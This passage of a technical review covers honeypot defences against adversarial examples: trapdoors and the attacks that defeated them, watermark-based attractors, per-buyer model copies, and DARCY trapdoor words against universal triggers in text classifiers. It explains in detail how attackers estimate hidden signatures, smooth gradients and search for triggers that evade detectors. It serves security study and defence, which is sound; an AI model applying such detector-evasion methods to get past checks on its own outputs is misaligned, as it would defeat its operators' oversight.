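Carlini and Wagner had already pursued both conditions together in 2017, against several of the ten detectors they tested. Shan and colleagues also describe an attacker who knows the trapdoor and tries to reduce both the loss and the chance of detection.

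### Whether a secret detector would help

Shan and colleagues assume that attackers have the model but not the detector. Carlini had the detector's code, so one could object that he broke the defence under conditions it was not designed for.

The vault attack mostly answers this objection. The signature is a property of the model, so anyone with the weights can estimate it without seeing the detector. The attacker also doesn't need the exact threshold, because any reasonable threshold will pass an input that is far less similar to the signature than clean images are.

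Shan and colleagues suggest retraining the model with a new trapdoor after a leak, which would make an old estimate of the signature useless. But an attacker who gets the new weights can estimate the new signature the same way, probably with the same program, while the owner has to train and distribute another model each time.

Hiding the weights as well would make attacks harder, but it would be a different defence from the one Shan and colleagues set out to build, and it would not fully protect the model. Carlini and Wagner used transfer attacks against detectors whose parameters the attacker did not know. The traffic-sign experiment also showed that a substitute trained on a trapdoored model's outputs inherits the trapdoor, so an attacker may be able to study the trapdoor in the substitute. That experiment used only ordinary attacks, so it did not test how well an attacker could avoid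 the original's signature by studying a substitute.

The way a service responds to an alarm can also reveal the secret. If it visibly rejects suspicious images, an attacker can learn something about where the threshold lies from every rejection. A service reveals less if it logs the alarm and returns an ordinary answer, much as a decoy server does.

### Random neurons and extra trapdoors

One of the two repairs gives the defender a secret that the weights don't contain. The detector compares the activations of only a random selection of neurons with the signature, and the defender can keep switching between selections. The attacker can still estimate the full signature but doesn't know which neurons the detector will check.

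The three-neuron model shows why this can work. The input (6, 3, 2) passed because its similarity to (1, 4, 8) was 0.54 over all three neurons. Suppose that the detector now ignores one neuron at random and keeps its threshold at 0.8:

| Neurons compared | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.65 | Accepted |
| First and third | 0.43 | Accepted |
| Second and third | 0.87 | Flagged |

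Most of the difference from the signature was in the first neuron, so when the detector ignores that neuron, the remaining activations resemble the trapdoor's signature again. To evade detection reliably, an attacker has to make the activations differ from the signature in nearly every selection of neurons, which is harder within the same limit on changes to the input.

The second-to-last layer of the MNIST network has 512 neurons, so a detector that used 5% of them, or about 26, could choose them in more than 10⁴³ ways. The attacker doesn't have to guess the selection, because an input whose activations resemble those of genuine images of the target label throughout the layer would pass the detector under nearly any selection. He and colleagues designed their Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to produce such inputs.

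The other repair plants several trapdoors for each label. Shan and colleagues expected these to cover more of the space of possible activations, so an attacker moving away from one trapdoor would be more likely to hit another. They also suggested that the extra trapdoors might remove some of the natural weak regions.

In tests of both repairs on MNIST, an attack counted as successful only if it produced the target label and passed the detector. Attacks succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic version, which had one trapdoor and used all neurons. Adding trapdoors alone made little difference. Sampling a random 5% of the neurons reduced the success rate to about 40%. Against the vault attack, combining 5% sampling with multiple trapdoors reduced it to below 40%.

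Extra trapdoors unsurprisingly did little, since an attacker who can estimate one signature can sort the ordinary attacks into groups and estimate several. Shan and colleagues did help the attacker by assuming it knew exactly how many trapdoors there were. But they also attributed part of the vault attack's lower success to errors in its estimates, and expected that more effort would reduce those errors.

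An attack success rate of 40% is a large improvement on 90%, but it is still far too high for a defence to rely on. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance, at least one of three would succeed 78% of the time. Real attempts are probably not independent, and a failed one may alert the operator, so the practical risk depends on whether the attacker can try again after failing. This repair would help more at a face scanner with a guard beside it than on a website where anyone can open a new account.

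The evidence for the repair is also limited. It comes from handwritten digits, the simplest of the four datasets, and Shan and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they had little time. Carlini had proposed the attacks to exploit the basic trapdoor design, so an attack designed for random sampling from the start might do better. Sampling fewer neurons also has a drawback for the defender, because a similarity computed from 26 neurons varies more between clean images than one computed from 512. A fair test would have to measure how much this increases the overlap in similarity between clean images and attacks.

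The amended paper's abstract still claims robustness against strong adaptive attacks, but its conclusion more accurately states that trapdoors "do have significant vulnerabilities".

### A second evaluation on CIFAR-10

In 2021 Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the trapdoor defence again, along with three other detectors that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet broken. Carlini was one of the five researchers, so the check was not entirely independent. They used the trained CIFAR-10 model that Shan and colleagues had released, which had a trapdoor for every label, and gave the attacker full access to the detector.

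Their paper is mainly about a weakness in the usual way of trying to meet two conditions at once, which is to minimise the sum of a score for each. Suppose an attack succeeds only when both scores are below zero. One candidate scores +1 on the label and −5 on the detector, for a total of −4. Another scores −1 on both, for a total of −2. The first has the lower total but fails because the classifier still labels it correctly, while the second succeeds.

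Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste", because the attacker has used part of the permitted change to fool a detector that was already fooled. Different weights for the two scores could fix the example, but the attacker doesn't know the right weights in advance, and the best weights may change during the search. Their attacks work on whichever condition the input still fails. The orthogonal version also tries not to undo progress on the other condition. Carlini had already split the objective in a similar way during his recorded session.

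Balancing an attack well also matters when evaluating a detector, because a badly balanced attack can fail against a weak one. The detector's designers may then mistake that failure for robustness.

Of the three other detectors, Dense Layer Analysis trains a second classifier to recognise adversarial inputs from the activations of the original classifier. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the model's predictions with those of a second network given a transformed version of the image. The steganalysis detector looks for unusual relations between neighbouring pixels, using methods developed to find hidden messages in images. The table gives the success rate of the better of the two new attacks when no pixel could change by more than 1% of its range.

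| Detector | Success rate in earlier tests | New attack, 5% false positives | New attack, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% |

Trapdoors did worst in both columns. Even when the detector rejected half of all clean images, 93% of the attacks got the target label and evaded detection. The detector did better than guessing only at false positive rates above 70%. This may be because it uses a simple test, the distance from one fixed direction, and an attacker can easily work out how to move away from that direction. The comparison is rough, however, because Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild the steganalysis detector and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, while they tested the other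 three on CIFAR-10.

They report a success rate against trapdoors, at 50% false positives, of above 99.9% in their text but 92–93% in their table. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Because converting the model from one programming framework to another could have introduced errors, they also sent their adversarial inputs to Shan and colleagues, who confirmed that the inputs evaded the original detector.

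The implications for the randomised repair are less clear. Bryniarski and colleagues describe a detector that ignores a random sample of neurons, but they don't say how large the sample is. Ignoring a few neurons would be a much weaker measure than keeping only 5% of them. By their description, the detector also leaves the same neurons out of both the signature and the comparison, whereas Shan and colleagues had proposed unpredictable switching. The result is strong evidence against the released CIFAR-10 version but only weak evidence against 5% sampling.

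*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) addresses the orthogonal attack from the defender's side. It proposes training a detector on inputs that an attacker has optimised to evade it, much as adversarial training does for a classifier. The trapdoor detector consists only of an average and a threshold, so it has no parts to train in this way. Adding them would sacrifice one of its main advantages, that the owner never has to guess what attacks will look like.

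### How other defences fared after similar tests

It was common for a defence to pass its designers' tests and then fail someone else's, as trapdoors did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences. Each defence's designers had tried to test it against adaptive attacks, but their evaluations were incomplete. Shan and colleagues' original evaluation of trapdoors was also incomplete. It covered attackers with detailed knowledge of the trapdoor, but the countermeasures it reported as failures were much weaker than Carlini's.

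Repairs made in response to a particular attack have a poor record too. Carlini (2024) describes a defence that was accepted at a top conference despite making claims he considered impossible. He broke it by changing one line of code. Its designers sent fixes, and a one-line change broke it for the third time.

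## Attractors: a watermark decoder added to the classifier

A trapdoor gives the attacker an easy route to a label, but its definition doesn't guarantee that the attacker's gradient leads there. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, raised this objection and proposed a decoy defined by the gradient itself. They fill the input space with points called attractors, so that an attack starting from almost any image will head for one nearby. The attractors come from a watermark decoder, a program that looks for hidden messages in images. The owner adds the decoder's outputs to the classifier's and doesn't have to train the classifier to have attractors.

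### A condition on the gradient

Every attack tries to raise or lower some quantity L, such as the model's output for one label. A point x₀ is a μ-attractor for L if every point x in some neighbourhood around it satisfies this condition:

cos(∇L(x), x₀ − x) ≥ 1 − μ

The gradient ∇L(x) points in the direction in which L rises fastest from x, and x₀ − x points straight to the attractor. The neighbourhood is the attractor's basin. With μ = 0.2, the cosine of the angle between the two directions must be at least 0.8, so the gradient may point up to 37° away from the attractor.

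For example, suppose an image has two pixels, and the attractor is 3 levels higher in the first and 4 levels higher in the second, so x₀ − x = (3, 4). A gradient of (4, 3) meets the condition because its cosine with that direction is 24/25 = 0.96, while a gradient of (4, −3) fails because its cosine is 0. Inside a basin, a small enough step along the gradient always brings the attacker closer to the attractor.

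Targeted attacks raise an output and untargeted attacks lower one, so the model needs attractors for both L and −L. Zhang and colleagues compare these attractors to potholes and bumps on a smooth slope.

A point may attract one kind of attack and not another, because the condition depends on L. Some attackers, for instance, see only the final label and not the outputs behind it. For them, the paper uses local density, which is the share of points in a small sphere around x that get a given label. In the paper's tests, the gradient of local density pointed only roughly towards the attractors.

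### Why a watermark decoder has attractors

A watermarking scheme hides a message in an image by changing its pixels slightly. The decoder scores each possible message against an image, and the score is high when the image carries that message. A good scheme can hide any message in any image without visible damage, so every image has close neighbours that carry each message. The decoder's score for a message peaks at the images that carry it, and these peaks are the attractors.

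Zhang and colleagues tried two schemes. Spread spectrum, the simpler one, treats a message m as a pattern with one value per pixel and measures its squared distance from the image:

D(x, m) = Σ αᵢ (xᵢ − mᵢ)²

If the weights αᵢ are all equal, the distance falls fastest in the direction of m, so the cosine in the definition is 1 everywhere. But each message has only one peak, which may be far from the image.

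With Quantization Index Modulation (QIM), the decoder's score for each message has many peaks. A message has one bit per pixel, and each bit value has several pixel values that encode it, called codewords. In the paper's illustration, which uses a step size of 64, the codewords are 32 and 160 for bit 0, and 96 and 224 for bit 1. If a pixel's value is 100 and the message has a 1 there, the score rises as the pixel darkens to 96, the nearest codeword for bit 1. If the message has a 0 there, the score rises as the pixel brightens to 160, the nearest codeword for bit 0.

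The decoder adds up these distances over all pixels, again with weights, and gives smaller totals higher scores. Each pixel has two codewords per bit, so each message has 2⁷⁸⁴ peaks in a 784-pixel MNIST digit.

With equal weights, the QIM gradient has the same magnitude at every pixel, however far the pixel is from its codeword, so it doesn't point exactly at the nearest peak. If one pixel is 4 levels from its codeword and another is 60 levels away, the cosine between the gradient and the direction to the peak is 0.75 for those two pixels. For many pixels with distances spread evenly between 0 and 64, the cosine is about 0.87, which meets the condition for μ = 0.2. In the paper's measurements on MNIST, it was above 0.8.

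A rough calculation shows why an attack affects these scores so strongly. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. With a step of 64, equal weights and random messages, each value is 32 levels from its codeword on average, for a total distance of about 98,000. The total typically varies by only about 1,000 between random messages, so a clean image gets nearly the same score for every message. An attacker who moves each value up to 8 levels towards the codewords of one message reduces that message's total by about 23,000. The defender benefits here because small changes add up across thousands of colour values in the decoder, as they do in a classifier.

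### Stitching the two together

The classifier C has one output per label. The owner picks as many messages as there are labels, so that the decoder W has the same number of outputs, and adds the two lists:

M(x) = (C(x) + W(x)) / |C(x) + W(x)|

Dividing by the total size rescales the outputs without changing which one is largest. Zhang and colleagues call the result a stitched model. The sum in effect ties label 5 to message 5, so an attacker who sees only M can't raise the output for label 5 without raising either the classifier's fifth output or the decoder's fifth score.

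For the decoy to work, the decoder must have little influence on the answer for a clean image but a large influence on the gradient. In measurements on MNIST, the classifier had larger outputs and the decoder had steeper gradients, which is consistent with this. If the decoder were given weight only when a watermark was present, the gradient around a clean image would be the ordinary classifier's. The paper uses such a model as its example of a trapdoor that does not attract attackers.

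The following made-up case has three labels, "stop", "yield" and "20 km/h", listed in that order:

| Input | Classifier's outputs | Decoder's scores | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 | 1.30, 0.67, 0.53 | stop |
| Targeted attack, aiming for "yield" | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.95, 0.50 | 1.15, 1.20, 0.55 | yield |
| Untargeted attack | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.55 | yield |

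Both attacks change the stitched model's prediction, but the classifier alone would still predict "stop". Most of the change is in the decoder's scores, where the defender can see it.

### Detecting attacks and recovering the label

The detector, which the paper calls a detection analyser, looks only at the decoder's scores. It flags an input if any of three conditions holds:

- The highest score is above a threshold U, which suggests a targeted attack.
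- The lowest score is below a threshold L, which suggests an untargeted attack.
- The standard deviation of the scores is above a threshold σ₀, which suggests that someone has optimised the sum.

(Here L is a number, not the attack objective.) With U = 0.8, L = 0.2 and σ₀ = 0.1, the detector would accept the clean stop sign and flag both attacks. The targeted attack scores 0.95 and the untargeted one scores 0.10, both with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

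Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds with statistical tests on clean and adversarial inputs, and used the same thresholds against every attack. Trapdoors have an advantage here because setting their thresholds requires only clean images.

A second component, the recovery analyser, is meant to restore the original label of a flagged input. For an untargeted attack, it returns the label with the lowest decoder score, since the attacker was trying to move the input away from that label. For a targeted attack, it returns the label that the classifier alone would give. Both rules return "stop" in the example. An input that meets only the third condition could come from either kind of attack, and the paper gives no rule for it.

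### Results against 18 attacks

The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten untargeted and eight targeted attacks. The models and attack settings came from DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. The QIM decoder used step sizes of 3 and 128, with more weight on the larger.

Clean accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 it was 90.1% for the original classifier, 90.0% for the stitched model, and 89.6% with the two analysers added. On MNIST the figures were 99.3%, 98.9% and 98.6%. The figures with the analysers are for a false positive rate of 0.5%, while the main attack results are for 5%.

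That difference matters because recovery seems to work badly on clean images. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detector flags 50 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and about 40 fewer images are classified correctly, so most of the flagged images that had the right label lose it. If the same proportion held at a false positive rate of 5%, accuracy would be about 86%.

The paper's main measure is the overall success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that change the label and also escape detection. DeepFool, for example, changed the stitched model's label on 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images, and the detector caught 98.1% of those, so the overall success rate was 0.995 × 0.019 = 1.9%. The table gives the results for seven of the attacks on CIFAR-10:

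| Attack | Changes the stitched model's label | Overall success, 5% false positives | Overall success, 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CW | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepFool | 99.5% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| JSMA | 100% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| Momentum FGSM, untargeted | 100% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| Momentum FGSM, targeted | 100% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| OptMargin | 100% | 18.1% | 18.9% |

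At a 5% false positive rate, 14 of the 18 attacks had an overall success rate below 5%. OptMargin, the most successful attack, looks for adversarial inputs that keep their wrong label when changed slightly. Momentum FGSM combines the current gradient with earlier ones, and JSMA pushes a few pixels to their darkest or brightest value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both of these attacks smooth out fine detail in the gradient, so only attractors with a large step size influence them much.

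The results at a 0.5% false alarm rate are a strength, since Shan and colleagues reported nothing below 2%. In the earlier example of a million images with 100 attacks among them, a detector that caught 98% of attacks at this rate would raise about 5,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 50 would be real. That proportion is still low, but it is ten times higher than at a 5% rate.

Overall attack success counts a detected attack as a failure even if the defence recovers the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the defence recovered the correct label for 99.1% of detected DeepFool inputs but only 10.9% of detected JSMA inputs. For a targeted attack like JSMA, it uses the classifier's own answer as the recovered label, so the attack had probably changed that answer as well as the decoder's scores. The defence therefore works much better when it can reject a flagged input than when it has to give an answer.

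On MNIST, the attractors also stopped many attacks without the detector's help. PGD changed the label on all images with the original classifier but on only 6.9% with the stitched model. The paper says the attractors confused the search. But SPSA, which doesn't use the model's gradient, changed the label on 21.1% with the stitched model. Athalye and colleagues list a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one as a symptom of gradient masking. The two attacks had different settings, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the MNIST model clearly still had some natural weak regions that PGD failed to reach.

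### Comparison with other detectors

The paper reports that DeepFool's overall success rate on CIFAR-10 was 1.9% against attractors, compared with 78.5% against MagNet, 90.8% against LID and 98.5% against Feature Squeezing. The other detectors did better in some cases. LID caught every untargeted momentum attack on CIFAR-10, while attractors missed 8.3%, and Feature Squeezing and MagNet both caught more OptMargin inputs on MNIST than attractors did.

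The comparison is shaky because Zhang and colleagues didn't run the other detectors. They copied those results from the DEEPSEC report, whose reliability was disputed after Carlini published a critique of the platform in 2019. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the controversy and say that DEEPSEC's results may favour the defender. They tested their own defence with a later, corrected version of the attacks, so the two sets of figures may not come from the same code.

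They also compared their results with those Shan and colleagues reported for trapdoors. With the same attack settings, attractors detected every CW attack on CIFAR-10, while trapdoors detected 96.2%.

None of these attacks used the analysers. The attackers could compute gradients through the stitched model, but they didn't know that it had two parts or that anyone would inspect the decoder's scores. The trapdoor defence had also done well against static attackers like these before Carlini broke it.

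### When the attacker sees the recovered label

In a harder test, the attacker could see the label the analysers returned and tried to make it wrong. DeepFool's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose only to 3.3%, but OptMargin reached 22.7% and targeted momentum FGSM 27.6%. The most successful attack, at 28.1%, used a universal perturbation, a single change that the attacker adds to every image.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Sign-OPT, a descendant of the Boundary Attack that uses only the classifier's final labels, on 1,000 images with 40,000 queries per image. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detector caught 99.6% of Sign-OPT's adversarial images on MNIST and 94.7% on CIFAR-10. This is some of the better evidence for the defence, because Sign-OPT doesn't use the gradient that the attractors were designed to alter.

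These tests don't include the kind of attack that broke trapdoors. Against attractors, such an attack would change the classifier's outputs while keeping the decoder's scores within the thresholds.

Such an attacker would need to know the messages or estimate them. The paper argues that an attacker might expose a trapdoor by averaging over many attacks, because the trapdoor's pattern is the same for every image, whereas a QIM attractor depends on where the image lies. But this argument is weaker for the step size of 128. Its codewords are 64 for bit 0 and 192 for bit 1, and the next ones fall outside the pixel range, so a pixel with this step has one fixed target value per message, whatever the image. Averaging over many attacks on the same label might well reveal those targets, and the decoder gives these pixels the most weight.

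### Separating the parts, and obfuscation

Anyone who can inspect the stitched model can find the classifier inside it and attack only that part. In the stop-sign example, such an attack might change the classifier's outputs to 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05 while leaving the decoder's scores at about 0.50, 0.52 and 0.48. The stitched model would then output "yield", and none of the three conditions would hold. Trapdoors don't have this problem because they are spread through the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

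Zhang and colleagues therefore propose obfuscation, which merges the two parts into one ordinary-looking network:

1. The owner builds a network with two alternative last layers on top of the same earlier layers. Each last layer has one output per label and one extra output.
2. Training alternates between the two. With the first last layer, the network learns to label ordinary images and to assign watermark patterns to the extra output. With the second, it learns to identify the watermark patterns and to assign ordinary images to the extra output.
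3. The owner adds the weights of the two last layers together and deletes the extra output.

The last layer only multiplies and adds, so adding the weights of two such layers has the same effect as adding their outputs. Suppose the neurons below have activations (1, 2), and the weights for one label are (3, 1) in one layer and (0, 2) in the other. The outputs are 5 and 4, which add up to 9. The merged weights are (3, 3), which also give 9. An attacker who sees only (3, 3) can't tell which two sets of weights were added.

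This model used spread spectrum. Its clean accuracy was 98.3% on MNIST and 89.1% on CIFAR-10, but it let more attacks through, with overall success rates on CIFAR-10 of 29.9% for OptMargin and 38.5% for DeepFool. According to the paper, an additional threshold that flags inputs whose top outputs are too close together could reduce DeepFool's rate to 0%, because DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two labels, where their outputs are nearly equal. An attacker who learned of the threshold could continue a little further past the boundary to avoid being flagged.

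Obfuscation also loses the main theoretical advantage of attractors. A real watermark decoder's formula gives it the right gradients. The obfuscated network is instead trained on ordinary images and watermark patterns, which fixes its outputs at those points but doesn't control the gradients between them. The paper criticises trapdoors for the same lack of control.

The researchers suspected that someone could get around their obfuscation, though they knew of no attack that did. They thought cryptographic methods required too much computation. They also thought their results suggested that attractors with secure obfuscation could be highly robust. But even perfect obfuscation can't stop a transfer attack from a model without attractors, and the researchers acknowledged that such attacks can be effective.

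### Smoothing the gradient

An attacker can largely cancel out the gradient of a QIM attractor with a small step size by averaging over a range wider than the step. With a step of 3, for example, the gradient for a pixel reverses direction every 3 levels. Averaging over nearby points changes little when the step is 128, because the gradient then keeps the same direction from 64 to 192.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with three variants of PGD. One averaged the current gradient with those from earlier steps, another averaged the gradients at random points near the image, and the third did both. Each attack restarted until it found an adversarial input, so its success depended only on whether the detector caught that input. The detector's false positive rate was 0.5%.

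| Averaging method | Stitched model, MNIST | Stitched model, CIFAR-10 | Obfuscated model, MNIST | Obfuscated model, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps | 17.6% | 22.5% | 36.6% | 44.3% |
| Nearby points | 6.3% | 6.9% | 38.3% | 46.0% |
| Both | 20.7% | 24.3% | 39.2% | 46.2% |

Ordinary PGD had succeeded on only 0.1% of CIFAR-10 images at this false positive rate. A simple change to the attack, made without any knowledge of the messages, raised its success rate on the stitched model to 24.3%. An attacker who can try several times would probably succeed within a few attempts.

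The obfuscated model did worse, but the table doesn't show that obfuscation was the cause, because the two models also used different decoders. The paper attributes the difference to the stitched model's two step sizes. That can't be the whole explanation, because a true spread spectrum decoder has one smooth slope per message, which averaging should barely affect. Perhaps the obfuscated network never learned such a slope.

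Zhang and colleagues published the final version at AsiaCCS, a security conference, in 2022. There are no known tests of the defence by other researchers, so all the known evidence for its robustness comes from its designers.

### A different decoder for every buyer

The same group later used attractors for a more modest purpose. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that sells one classifier to many customers, for instance in cars. A malicious buyer can freely test inputs on their own copy, then use the successful ones, such as a doctored road sign, against everyone else's.

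The seller adds a decoder to each copy of the classifier, with different random messages for each copy. An attack then moves toward a different place in each copy. The defence uses no detector. Buyers see only final labels, and the seller keeps the weights on its own server or in protected hardware, which largely avoids the problem of separable parts.

The group tested this with attacks that need only final labels. One of these, HopSkipJump, still fooled the attacker's own copy on 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images, but only 2.5% of the resulting inputs also fooled another copy. When the seller instead trained each copy separately from scratch, 5.8% fooled another copy. With spread spectrum decoders, 47.7% did, probably because these decoders have so few attractors. A QIM decoder added 2 kilobytes to each copy, while training another copy took over an hour.

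Buyers who pool their copies can weaken the protection. If they average the outputs of many copies, the classifier's part stays the same, but the random decoders' parts differ and partly cancel out. The group designed such an attack, based on DeepFool, and it succeeded steadily more often against another copy as the number of pooled copies grew.

In response, Zhang, Fang and Chang's *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) made the decoder's weight depend on the image. They had noticed that successful attacks changed mainly the decoder's outputs or mainly the classifier's, rarely both equally. The classifier's outputs changed most when the image started near a boundary between labels. The new weight is therefore high near a boundary, almost zero at medium distances, and high again far away, where it is just too low to change the classifier's answer. For example, if the classifier's top two outputs are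 0.95 and 0.03 and the decoder's scores range from 0.3 to 0.7, the weight can be just under (0.95 − 0.03) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 2.3.

With this change, the success rate of the pooled DeepFool attack on CIFAR-10 levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies. The success rate of a pooled version of the Boundary Attack, which could handle only ten copies, rose more slowly than before, but it was unclear whether it would level off.

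Attacks on a single copy also became less successful, with HopSkipJump's success rate falling from 97.5% to 44.3%. That comparison may be unfair, because the new tests limited the L2 size of the change to 1.0. The figures for the old method are identical to those in the earlier paper, which mentions no such limit. The designers also hope the changing weight will make attacks loop without reaching an answer. If so, this part of the protection works like gradient masking, and a better search might overcome it.

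In *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the decoy to identify the attacker. They replace the watermark decoder with a small trained network, the tracer, whose outputs change sharply when an image changes slightly. Every copy of the classifier has the same tracer, with its outputs in a different order. An investigator who finds a doctored image runs it through each tracer and subtracts the output for the correct label from the output for the wrong one. The copy with the largest difference is probably the one the attacker used. With five copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, this method identified the right copy more than 97% of the time.

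## Trapdoors in text classifiers

Attacks on image classifiers usually compute a new change for every image, but an attack on a text classifier can use one short string of words that gives almost any text the wrong label. Le, Park and Lee (2021), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, defended against this attack by training classifiers to treat certain words as trapdoors. As far as they knew, their method, DARCY, was the first honeypot defence for text classifiers.

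### Universal triggers

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the universal trigger attack. A universal trigger is a fixed sequence of words, word fragments or characters that makes a model give a chosen answer when added to the beginning or end of any input. For example, adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The best one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%.

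Anyone can use a trigger without access to the model, and triggers found on one model often work on others. Wallace and colleagues found the trigger "nobody" using two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On a third model, not used in the search, the word cut accuracy from 91% to 0.5% on pairs where one sentence does follow from the other.

The search looks for trigger words s that solve this problem:

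minimise the average of loss(s + x, t) over many texts x

Here s + x is the text with the trigger added, and t is the target label. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can't change a word slightly. However, the classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. The attack uses this gradient to estimate what would happen if word w replaced word v:

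estimated change in loss = (embedding of w − embedding of v) · gradient

In an invented sentiment classifier with two-number embeddings, "the" is at (1, 1) and the gradient of the loss there is (−2, 1). Replacing "the" with "midnight", at (3, 0), changes the loss by an estimated (2 × −2) + (−1 × 1) = −5. Replacing it with "gravel", at (0, 2), gives +3. If the loss is 2.3, it can't fall by 5. The estimate is unreliable because a gradient describes small movements and a change of word is a large one.

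The attack therefore uses the estimates only to rank the vocabulary. It starts from a neutral trigger such as "the the the", tries the best-ranked words in each position on a batch of texts, and keeps those with the lowest measured loss. It uses beam search, which carries several partial triggers forward at once, and repeats the process until the trigger stops changing.

### Why this attack suits a decoy

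A trigger has to work on many texts, so it can't rely on weaknesses specific to one text. A trapdoor word works on nearly all texts because the owner trained the model that way, so it should be one of the few words that give a low average loss. Le and colleagues found that the search usually ended at the same few trapdoors, even when starting from different random words.

Undefended models also have universal triggers, so an attack may find one of these instead of the trapdoor. In Le and colleagues' tests, a natural two-word trigger cut the accuracy of a film-review classifier to below 2%. TextFooler, an attack that chooses word replacements separately for each review, left accuracy at 26% or 70%, depending on the target label.

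### Choosing the trapdoor words

DARCY has three requirements for trapdoor words. The first, fidelity, is that a word should move texts away from their original labels even before the model has learned it as a trapdoor. "Awful" would be a poor trapdoor for the positive label because training would have to work against its meaning. The second, robustness, requires several trapdoors per label in case an attacker discovers or avoids one. The third, class awareness, requires trapdoors to have similar embeddings if they share a label and dissimilar ones if they don't, because they could otherwise interfere with each other.

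The search for the words has five steps:

1. Train the classifier for one pass through the data, then average its last-layer outputs over the texts of each label.
2. For the label to be protected, collect words with embeddings near its existing trapdoors, and remove any that are near another label's trapdoors.
3. Pick about 300 of these words at random, add each in turn to the texts that have other labels, and average the outputs.
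4. Choose the word whose average is least similar to the averages of the other labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each label until every label has K trapdoors.

The search is greedy, meaning it picks the best available word at each step and never revisits the choice. Finding five trapdoors per label took 14 seconds for a film-review dataset with 19,000 different words.

Suppose a classifier's average output for negative reviews is (3, 4), and the owner wants a trapdoor for "positive". Adding "lantern" to the negative reviews changes the average to (4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to (3, 4). Adding "velvet" instead changes it to (12, 5), with a similarity of 0.86. The search selects "velvet", which has the lower similarity. In the next round it might select "satin", whose embedding is close to that of "velvet".

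In practice, the search sometimes chose trapdoor words whose meaning contradicted their label. On one dataset, its trapdoors for the positive label included "hard-to-swallow" and "overmanipulative", and those for the negative label included "well-made". A model trained for only one pass may not yet have learned the sentiment of such rare words. Le and colleagues also warn that the search could pick up social biases in the data and use them as trapdoors.

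### Planting and detecting them

The owner plants the words through training, as with image trapdoors. In the invented example, the negative review "the plot drags" gets a copy that reads "velvet satin the plot drags" and is labelled "positive". The trapdoor ratio controls how many texts get such a copy. Le and colleagues recommend at most 15%, because at a very high ratio the detector can memorise the trapdoor words instead of learning what they have in common.

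The detector is a second, small network that takes the classifier's last-layer output and learns to return a value near 1 for texts with a trapdoor and near 0 for clean texts. (The formula in the paper mistakenly reverses these values.) Searching each text for the trapdoor words would be easier, but it would miss attacks that end at a closely related word. One network covers all the trapdoors, whereas the image version needs a signature and a threshold for each.

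Suppose an attacker searches the defended classifier for a trigger word that makes it label negative reviews as positive, and the top three candidates are "velvet", "satin" and "midnight". The first two are planted trapdoors, and the third is a natural weak point. If the attacker uses "velvet", the detector flags the result. A more cautious attacker skips the first word on the list. If "velvet" were the only trapdoor, that attacker would use "midnight" and probably escape detection. Because "satin" is also a trapdoor, skipping one word isn't enough to avoid the detector.

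### Words instead of pixels

Unlike an image trapdoor, which has to be faint, a trapdoor word can have as strong an effect as the owner likes, because the usual limit in text is the number of added words and every word counts equally towards it.

The search can also replace "the" with any other word in one step, so it doesn't need a continuous slope leading to the trapdoor. But the trapdoor must rank high enough for the attack to try it, and the beam search in Le and colleagues' tests considered at most 40 words at a time. DARCY's training lowers the loss for texts that contain the trapdoor but doesn't directly control this ranking. Once the attack tries the trapdoor, its low measured loss makes it a likely choice.

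An attacker could also try every word in the vocabulary on a sample of texts. With 19,000 words this is feasible, and it would reveal every strong one-word trigger, natural or planted. Trying every two-word trigger would take far more work, because there are 361 million ordered pairs.

Ordinary texts can contain trapdoor words by accident, which is a disadvantage for the defender. One of DARCY's trapdoors was "cherry", which an honest reviewer might well use. A photograph is very unlikely to contain a particular square of random pixel values by accident.

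It is also harder to judge how noticeable an attack is. Le and colleagues added a three-word trigger to the end of news articles, which reduced a fake-news classifier's accuracy to 5% on real articles and 16% on fake ones. When 78 people rated the articles' readability from 1 to 10, the trigger lowered the average score by at most 0.7. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) studied triggers in contract clauses with 19 participants, who were less likely to notice triggers without word fragments.

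### Results against attackers who don't know about the trapdoors

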